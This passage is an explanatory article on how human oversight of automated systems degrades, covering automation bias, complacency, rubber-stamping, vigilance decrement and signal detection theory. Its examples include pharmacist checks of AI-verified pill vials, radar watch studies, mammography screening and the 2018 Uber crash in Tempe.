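# Automation bias and rubber-stamping: how human oversight degrades when people supervise automated systems

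## What does it mean to supervise an automated system, and how can supervision fail?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Rubber-stamping is approving something as a formality, without a review that could change the result. Both are ways human oversight of machines breaks down. Psychologists and engineers have studied such breakdowns since the 1940s, first among radar operators, later among pilots, plant operators and doctors, and recently among people who take advice from AI or approve what it does.

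People who supervise an automated system tend to miss its failures, accept its wrong advice and slowly lose the skill to do the work themselves. These risks tend to grow as the system gets more reliable, because a supervisor who almost never sees a failure has little reason to look for one and little practice handling one.

### Supervisory control

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explained the name by comparing the arrangement to managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the manager. When a computer replaces the staff, the supervisor sees the process only through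 the computer and cannot follow everything at once. Even with all the information, the supervisor might not be able to weigh every relevant factor.

Supervising an automated system is a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A lift operator is about the simplest case. The doors close by themselves, and the operator presses a button to reopen them when he sees someone about to step in. Sheridan's short statement on the field, *Automation*, lists six functions because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. This distinction is useful because a person can see that something is wrong, and have the authority to stop it, without knowing what the fault is.

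A supervisor may watch a process for signs of trouble, judge a machine's advice, approve its actions before they take effect, or stand by to take over. Many jobs combine all four, including checking the output of a pharmacy's dispensing system. Lester and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, ran a trial of this task with photographs from a mail-order pharmacy, where a robot counts pills into a vial, labels it, photographs the contents and puts on the cap. The pharmacist compares the photograph with a reference picture of the prescribed drug and accepts or rejects the vial. Software can also assess whether the pictures match. A pharmacist in charge of such a robot would watch its run, judge the software's assessments, approve each vial before it goes to a patient, and fill prescriptions by hand if the robot broke down.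 The average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and pharmacists spend between 30% and 48% of their time on verification.

### How the pharmacist's check can fail

The simplest failure is missing an error, which can happen even without bad advice from the system. The pharmacist looks at the photograph and passes a vial with the wrong pills in it. Thirty pharmacists in the trial each checked 100 vials with AI help and 100 without. Working alone, they rejected only 81.2% of the misfilled vials, although about one vial in four was misfilled. Real misfills are presumably much rarer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. People also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. Researchers analyse both effects with signal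 detection theory, which measures separately how well a watcher can tell bad vials from good ones and how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a bad one.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. Suppose a pharmacist checks photographs of vials filled by a robot. After months of correct vials, she opens only one photograph in ten, then one in fifty. Whether she is complacent depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. If it misfilled one vial in a million, opening every photograph might waste her time, and an occasional spot check would be reasonable. Complacency doesn't require a bad outcome, because a pharmacist can check far too little for a year and, by luck, send out no misfilled vials.

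The pharmacist makes a commission error if she acts on wrong automated advice, such as by accepting a misfilled vial because the software marked it as a match. If the software displays only warnings and shows none for this vial, she may miss the fault because nothing flagged it, which is an omission error. The same misfilled vial can lead to either error, depending on how the designers built the display.

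Lester and colleagues tested wrong advice in both directions. Half of the pharmacists saw yes-or-no marks for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a chart of how uncertain the model was. When the software wrongly rejected a correct vial, pharmacists with only the marks accepted it 81.2% of the time and those with the chart 86.2%, compared with 94.6% for pharmacists without help. When the software approved a misfilled vial, the marks-only group caught it 76.7% of the time and the chart group 83.3%. This is weak evidence for displaying uncertainty, because each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw only two such vials, so the groups differed by two decisions out of thirty. The researchers had also lowered the software's accuracy from about 98% to 79% to fit enough errors into the session, and they used different pictures for the unaided checks. Correct advice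 raised the rejection of misfilled vials from 81.2% without help to 91.8% with only the marks and 96.1% with the chart.

People who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it intervene more slowly and less effectively. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is central to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". Suppose a robot that fills vials in a pharmacy stops working. The pharmacist has to find out which vials it had finished, work out what went wrong and fill the rest by hand, which she has not done for two years. Her skills are rusty, and she may also have lost situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the same combination in medical AI, where people get control back with weakened skills and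 without a clear idea of what the automation had been handling.

The pharmacist may also sign without reviewing. Such rubber-stamping need not involve any trust in the machine, though it can look like complacency from outside. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A pharmacist who must justify rejections in writing but not acceptances is under the same kind of pressure, and might keep agreeing with software she thinks poorly of.

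### Too much reliance and too little

Too much suspicion of an automated system can also do harm. A pharmacist who throws out good vials delays patients' medicine and wastes time that she could have spent on the bad ones. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out a vocabulary that covers both too much trust and too little. Use means operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how it will affect human performance, so the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

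False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the fault is when they set the alarm. Suppose the robot misfills one vial in 1,000, and the checking software flags 99% of misfilled vials but also 2% of good ones. In a run of 100,000 vials, the software would flag 99 of the 100 misfills and 1,998 of the 99,900 good vials, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be real. A pharmacist who has cleared a long string of false flags will be tempted to clear the next one without much thought, even though the software is accurate by most standards.

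Overreliance means accepting wrong machine output, and underreliance means rejecting right machine output. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. Sheridan and Hennessy had already pointed out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real merits. An operator who distrusts a sound system will spend extra time checking it and, past some point, will prefer to do the task by hand. They also reported a study in which fairly inexperienced operators chose to hand a task to a computer although readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) likewise noted that operators both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much.

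The pharmacy trial also found underreliance, and this finding rests on far more decisions than its result on wrongly approved vials. When the software correctly approved a vial, pharmacists with the plain marks accepted it 99.2% of the time, but pharmacists with the uncertainty chart did so only 94.1% of the time, about the same as with no help. Each pharmacist saw 60 such vials. Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart introduced doubt and made people more cautious in general, and they consider the extra double-checks worthwhile in a pharmacy. The checks might not be worthwhile where a needless rejection does more harm.

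### Where complacency and automation bias overlap

Complacency concerns how a person monitors a machine, so it can occur even when the machine gives no advice, as with a robot that fills vials. Automation bias concerns how a person decides, and it requires an aid whose output, or lack of output, the person can use in place of evidence. The pharmacist shows both when she accepts a green mark without opening the photograph, because she has checked too little and has used the mark in place of the evidence.

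Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of experiments together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

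Automation bias turned out to be less closely tied to multitasking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces alongside a computer's interpretation, so divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. More recently, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* has applied the 1997 vocabulary to surgeons who use AI. It adds that uncritical acceptance becomes more likely when a language model offers a fluent, coherent recommendation, because people put less effort into working out an alternative.

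### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person does not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A pharmacist who sees the software's green mark and accepts the wrong vial without looking at the photograph of the pills shows the weak form. A pharmacist who looks, sees that the imprint on the pills does not match, and still accepts the vial because the software is usually right shows the strong form.

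Either label applies only if contrary evidence was available, which Jovchevski and colleagues take to mean that someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised it as contradictory by making a proper effort. If the system's design or an unreasonable workload makes the evidence practically inaccessible, they don't count the resulting error as automation bias. A pharmacist who has two seconds per vial and misses a faint imprint is not biased. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" seems to fit her case better, and using it places the blame on whoever set the pace.

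Weak bias amounts to negligence when the evidence was within reach. The pharmacist intended no harm, but her role gave her a duty to look, and she ought to have known better. Strong bias is a matter of deference, which Jovchevski and colleagues define as treating another's judgment as more authoritative than one's own simply because of where it comes from. They accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably and clearly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify. But they object when a reviewer has seen contrary evidence and defers anyway, because the reviewer then replaces reasons about the case with a reason about the machine's record. A record of being usually right doesn't show whether the machine is right about this vial, which is what the pharmacy employs a reviewer to consider.

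A sceptic can answer that strong bias is often sensible when a person is unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Of those switches, 29 improved the estimate and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The experimenters did not control for the experts' confidence, so some of the 38 may have been reasonable decisions that turned out wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with an imagined loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy without much confidence, then defers to an AI score that he knows is based on data with too few similar applicants. They argue that his low confidence does not excuse him. This reply works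 for the loan officer because he had a specific reason to distrust that score. It works less well for a pathologist who knows only that the AI is generally good, since a wrong result does not by itself show that the trust was misplaced.

Assigning blame after an accident is harder still, because an approval log holds the same entry whether the pharmacist never looked, looked but deferred to the system, or signed under pressure from her employer. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know at least whether she opened the photograph, how much time she had to decide, and what consequences she would have faced for rejecting.

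### Human oversight as a safeguard

These distinctions matter more now that laws and AI developers routinely name human oversight as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and developers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a computer's command line, often have the agent ask a person's permission before a risky step. Jovchevski and colleagues find a similar demand in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many hold that a person must exercise moral judgment over any decision to kill. They consider a human presence necessary in such decisions but not sufficient. They also find an error that a person approves out of deference morally more troubling than the same error by a system with explicit authority to act alone, though not everyone will accept that ranking. In practice, an organisation that relies on a reviewer for protection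 may also leave out other protections. If the reviewer then catches nothing, the people affected could be worse off than under a system that everyone knew to be unsupervised.

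## Why do people miss rare events when they keep watch?

People miss rare events for at least two reasons. Their attention lapses during a long watch, and they start to demand more evidence before reporting something that almost never happens. Psychologists have studied the decline in detection over a watch since the 1940s, and they still disagree about how much each reason contributes. This matters to anyone who employs a checker, because a rest break may cure lapses without changing how much evidence the checker demands.

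### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to do well, yet they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on armoured-vehicle crews, reports that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth did the study and published his results in 1948.

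Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face like the hand of a clock, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report it. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found much the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

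Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. People who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered fully. Others watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came. The call could not have rested their eyes, so at least part of the decline must have been quickly reversible without rest. Telling another group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone made no difference. Noyes, in a short history of the field, adds that feedback helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

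### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be noticing fewer or may have become more reluctant to report them, and the share of signals detected is not enough to tell which. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers began using in the early 1960s, separates the two explanations by also counting false reports.

The theory assumes that each item, whether a movement of the pointer or an X-ray image, gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies even among items of the same kind, so some harmless items look suspicious and some real signals look harmless. In the standard version, the evidence from non-signals and the evidence from signals follow bell curves of the same width, with the signal curve further to the right. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the observer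 cannot tell signals from non-signals, and at d' = 4 the curves barely overlap.

The observer also has to decide how much evidence is enough. The criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. A positive c means a strict observer, who reports only strong evidence. Reporting a real signal is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal that isn't there is a false alarm. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

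hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Suppose that a watcher starts a shift by reporting 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals. Her sensitivity (d') is then 2 and her criterion (c) is 0. An hour later she reports only 69% of signals. If her false alarms have also fallen, to 7%, her d' is still 2 and only her criterion has changed, to 0.5. If her false alarms have risen to 31%, her criterion is still 0 but her d' has halved. The fall in hits is the same in both cases, but her ability to tell signals from non-signals has declined only in the second. *Beyond detection rate*, from 2025, criticizes vigilance research for still relying largely on detection rates alone.

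### Why a sensible observer misses most rare signals

An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a signal only when it is more likely than not to be there. That depends on the evidence and also on how common signals are. With the two bell curves above, evidence at a distance x to the right of the midpoint is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal. If a share p of all items are signals, the odds against a signal before looking are (1 − p)/p. The best cut-off is the point where the evidence exactly offsets those odds. Writing β for the odds that the evidence has to overcome, this gives

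c = ln β / d', where β = (1 − p)/p

When half the items are signals, β is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the best criterion is neutral. When 1 item in 100 is a signal, β is 99. For an observer with d' = 2, the best criterion is then ln 99 / 2, or about 2.3, and the hit rate is Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%. The observer therefore misses about 90% of the signals, even though d' has not changed.

| Share of items that are signals | Best criterion c (d' = 2) | Signals missed | False alarms among non-signals |
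|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

In 10,000 items with 100 signals, this strict observer would miss about 90 signals and raise about 5 false alarms, about 95 errors in total. A neutral observer would miss only 16 signals but raise about 1,570 false alarms. Someone who never looked and never reported anything would make 100 errors, only five more than the strict observer. So a low overall error rate is weak evidence that a checker of rare faults is doing anything useful.

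The calculation changes if misses are worse than false alarms. The odds then have to be multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 99 × 1/99 = 1, and the best criterion is neutral again even though signals are rare. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the neutral observer's errors in 10,000 items would total about 3,140 units and the strict observer's about 8,940.

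The criterion shifts with the consequences the observer personally feels, so a pharmacist who has to justify only her rejections has reason to demand strong evidence before rejecting a vial, however much a bad one harms the patient. Rewards can have the opposite effect. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect.

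When a system is very reliable, an observer is likely to miss a much larger share of its faults. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says of bank staff who review AI output that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". If one case in a million were faulty, an observer with a sensitivity (d') of 2 who minimised total errors would catch fewer than one in 100 million of the faults. Better sensitivity helps a great deal when faults are less rare. With 1 fault in 100 cases, raising d' from 2 to 4 would cut the misses from 90% to about 20%.

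### The prevalence effect in baggage and breast screening

In the clock test the signal was gone in a second. A baggage screener or radiologist looks at an image that stays on the screen until they move on, so rarity might not have affected them in the same way. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 with mock baggage images. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1 in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the same fourfold rise and notes similar results in simpler searches, such as finding a T among Ls. Radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

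The 2005 volunteers may have been less strict than the theory recommends. If their criterion was neutral when targets were common, their 7% miss rate implies a sensitivity (d') of about 3. An observer with that sensitivity who minimised errors would miss about half of the targets when only 1 image in 100 contained one, and the volunteers missed fewer. This comparison is rough because searching a cluttered image involves more than weighing one piece of evidence.

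The best test outside the laboratory is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Radiologists who later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was an experiment, missed 12%. Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the difference, since people presumably try harder when they think the patients are real. False alarms fell when cancer was rare, as expected if radiologists used a stricter criterion for flagging a case, but the drop was not statistically significant.

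Real prevalence is even lower. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives a prevalence well below 1% for both cancer screening and airport baggage. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites field miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures can't show how much rarity contributes, because a concealed weapon or a faint tumour would be hard to find even if it were common.

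Besides adopting a stricter criterion, people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed lay in areas they had never looked at directly. Being more willing to report weak evidence would not have helped them find these cancers, because they had not gathered the evidence. In some laboratory tasks, people also get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon.

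The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices. The researchers suggest this was because the task was fairly easy. That fits the theory, since the criterion matters less when d' is high. The effect has also been hard to remove. Of seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in one set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they raised false alarms too.

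### Why detection falls during a watch

The rarity of signals explains why a watcher might miss many of them from the start, but it does not by itself explain why the same watcher does worse after half an hour. There are three main explanations for this decline.

According to the resource account, watching is hard work because telling signals from non-signals without a pause uses up mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended this account in 2008 in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. According to the underload account, watching is so dull that alertness drops and the mind wanders. A third account is that watchers see as well as ever but report fewer signals, because they come to need stronger evidence before reporting one.

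Workload ratings are evidence against the idea that people miss rare events simply because they have too little to do. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as a substantial mental burden on a standard NASA questionnaire. They also ran a version of the task designed to encourage mindlessness, in which people pressed a button for every ordinary event and did not press it for a signal. Detection declined just as it did in the usual version, and people reported equally high workload and stress. This evidence is weaker against mind-wandering, because bringing one's attention back to a dull display is tiring and would presumably raise the ratings too.

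The effect of event speed gives the resource account better support. Watchers do worse when non-signals come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same. Someone who was only adjusting to the rarity of signals would have no reason to do worse. But the effect of Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain with the resource account, because a short message gives no time to recover. A loss of alertness or motivation explains it more easily.

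The main evidence for the criterion account is that false alarms often fall along with hits. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that the criterion became somewhat stricter with time while sensitivity held steady. One explanation is that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and adjust as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, the decline over a watch is partly a prevalence effect that takes half an hour to develop.

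Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether sensitivity falls as well. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found a clear loss of sensitivity using a clock whose hand paused briefly. Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many with slower or easier tasks.

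Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this loss of sensitivity is an artefact. In many modern tasks, watchers make almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall when they adopt a stricter criterion for responding. Only the hit rate falls, and the standard formula then gives a lower value for sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. Most non-targets were household objects, which nobody would mistake for animals, but one group also saw words for creatures without four legs, as often as they saw targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers counted all non-targets together, but not when they compared targets only with the creatures without four legs. In that comparison, the criterion still became stricter.

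That experiment shows that the artefact can happen, but not that it accounts for every earlier result. Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal arguing that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree with that criticism. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals to separate lapses of attention from poor discrimination, since people who are not paying attention miss even strong signals. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses late in the watch. When other researchers applied the method to a much larger data set, however, the evidence pointed to lapses rather than lower sensitivity.

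A stricter criterion for reporting a signal is therefore the best-supported part of the decline, and lapses look increasingly important. Sensitivity probably also falls somewhat in fast, demanding tasks. No single account explains all the findings, and Klein and Feltmate expect that several causes act together.

### How well the laboratory predicts real watches

People missed rare events in real aircraft before researchers studied the problem in laboratories, but the size and timing of the decline measured in experiments do not apply directly to real work. Many experiments use around 30 signals an hour, while someone watching a reliable machine may wait months for one. To measure sensitivity, researchers often choose tasks that produce many false alarms or ask for a confidence rating after every item, which makes the task less like real monitoring.

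More complicated displays can also prevent the decline. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Other researchers found that dividing attention among three displays made the decline start almost at once, and nobody has fully reconciled these results.

Individuals differ too. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites an experiment in which 20% to 50% of the participants showed no decline. An employer would be relying too heavily on Mackworth's curve if they assumed that every watcher was reliable for the first 20 minutes. The mammography result is a better guide to real checking because it compares the same cancers in ordinary work and in a test.

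### The Tempe crash

People can also miss rare events because they aren't looking. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett suggested that part of the decline in detection comes from the watcher's repeated decisions about whether to attend to the display. A fatal crash in Arizona showed how serious a failure to look can be.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator sat in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's job was to watch the road and the system, hold her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

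The car's design depended heavily on the operator. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path. When it recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. In effect, the engineers had set a strict criterion for braking and relied on the operator to handle the system's misses. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

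The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and video from inside the car shows her looking down towards it for nearly a third of the trip. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash.

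This case is poor evidence for the vigilance decrement Mackworth described, because his participants were trying to watch. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and the operator broke a clear company rule. But she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The Board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

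The Board also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, because the company assessed risks poorly, oversaw operators ineffectively and lacked measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left no second person to keep watch. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

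## Why do people check a machine less as it becomes more reliable?

People check a reliable machine less because they seldom find errors and because other work competes for their attention. Checking takes time, so some of this decline is sensible. It becomes complacency when people check less than the remaining risk warrants, but someone who has never seen the machine fail has little idea how large that risk is.

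### The 1993 experiment

Accident investigators had blamed complacency for years before *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first controlled measurement of its effect. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to notice.

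Everyone worked for four 30-minute sessions. For some participants, the software was equally reliable throughout, catching either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, while those whose software varied detected about four-fifths.

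When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. They could evidently recognise a failure when they attended to the display, so they probably missed failures in the busier version because tracking and fuel management took their attention away. People with nothing else to do can still monitor poorly. Mackworth's participants also had only one task and missed many signals, though each signal lasted only a moment.

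The experiment is weaker evidence about reliability itself. People did much worse when the software's reliability was constant than when it changed, even if the software missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions throughout. Those people had plenty of failures to find, so the rarity of failures can't explain their result. Perhaps the other participants kept checking because the changes made them unsure of the software. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo came closer to testing the effect of high reliability in 2007, using systems that failed less often. They found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose.

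### Experienced operators and first failures

Even professionals, who know what a failure can lead to, can miss more problems when they have automated help. In 2001, Scott Galster and Parasuraman found that general aviation pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated aid than without one. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with software that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. The software helped when it was right, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to find it than when they worked without the software.

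In most of these experiments, the automation failed often enough for people to learn that it could. Someone supervising a good system at work may not see a failure for months. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman imitated this in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only monitored the same display. They were also less likely to notice it if it happened late in the session than if it happened early.

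An experiment with a single failure records only one hit or miss per person, so its estimates are rough. It probably also overstates how well people monitor, because half an hour without a fault is short and volunteers in a laboratory may suspect that the experimenter has something planned. A first failure usually makes people check more for a while, which is one reason some trainers let operators experience failures during training.

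### How attention produces both problems

Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. An automated task seems to run without help, so an operator with other work gives more attention to the tasks that need action. How much attention shifts depends on the person, the workload, and how reliable and consistent the machine is.

As long as the machine works, checking it less has no visible effect. An uneventful shift seems to confirm that less checking is safe, so the operator checks even less on the next one. A failure can interrupt this loop, but only if the operator learns about it. A pharmacist who passes a misfilled vial and never hears from the patient still believes it was filled correctly, so she has no new reason to check more carefully.

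Automation bias can develop in the same way when the machine gives advice, as the person's attention shifts from the evidence to the advice. This can happen even when the evidence is in view, because people can look straight at a number without taking it in. In 1997 Indramani Singh and colleagues moved the monitored gauges to the centre of the screen so that participants no longer had to look far from their manual task, but participants still missed failures when the automation was consistent. A log showing that a reviewer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer examined it.

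Ordinary learning may be enough to produce the loop. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation in which a network of simple units learns by adjusting the connections between them. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the recovery that occurs when the task is occasionally returned to the person. This doesn't establish that people learn the same way, but it reduces the need to explain complacency by carelessness.

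The attentional account is a less complete explanation of automation bias. It fits people who never consult the contrary evidence, but is harder to reconcile with the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment, who had made their own assessments before some of them switched to the AI's answer.

### When less checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. A person monitoring several displays must look away from each one some of the time. Even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss a failure that comes and goes while they are looking elsewhere. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

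For a reviewer who handles separate cases, the standard is fairly easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, h the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of the check. A check is worth making if

p × h × L > c

Suppose a check finds 80% of errors, an error costs $5,000, and a check costs $2 in reviewer time. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the expected saving from a check is 0.001 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $4, which is more than the check costs. If the machine is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the expected saving is $0.40, and the organisation would lose an average of $1.60 per check. Checking breaks even at one error in 2,000 cases.

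Checking all 100,000 cases would cost $200,000. With the less reliable machine, checking would catch about 80 of the 100 errors and prevent $400,000 in losses. With the more reliable machine, it would catch 8 of the 10 errors and prevent $40,000 in losses, so each $5,000 error avoided would cost $25,000 in checking.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much an error costs. At one error in 10,000 cases, a $2 check is still worthwhile if an error costs more than $25,000. A sensible reviewer might therefore stop opening routine cases after the machine improves but keep opening those where a mistake would be very expensive. The calculation treats each error separately, so it would understate the value of a check that reveals a fault affecting thousands of other cases.

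*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard for monitoring several displays at once. It models the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, and finds that this pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with blaming complacency for the poor detection.

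This result supports part of Moray and Inagaki's argument by showing that poor detection can have another cause. It doesn't support the idea that the participants were right to treat reliable automation differently. It also doesn't apply directly to someone reviewing separate cases, because each extra check takes effort and the benefit of checking falls in proportion to the error rate.

### Why reviewers still check too little

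The calculation gives the right amount of checking for someone who bears the whole cost of an error and knows how likely errors are. Most reviewers are not in that position. A bank employee who approves a bad automated decision doesn't pay the $5,000, but checking takes effort and puts her behind on her quota.

If she bears the full $2 cost of the check but only a tenth of the loss, through the chance of a reprimand, she will compare $2 with a tenth of the real saving.

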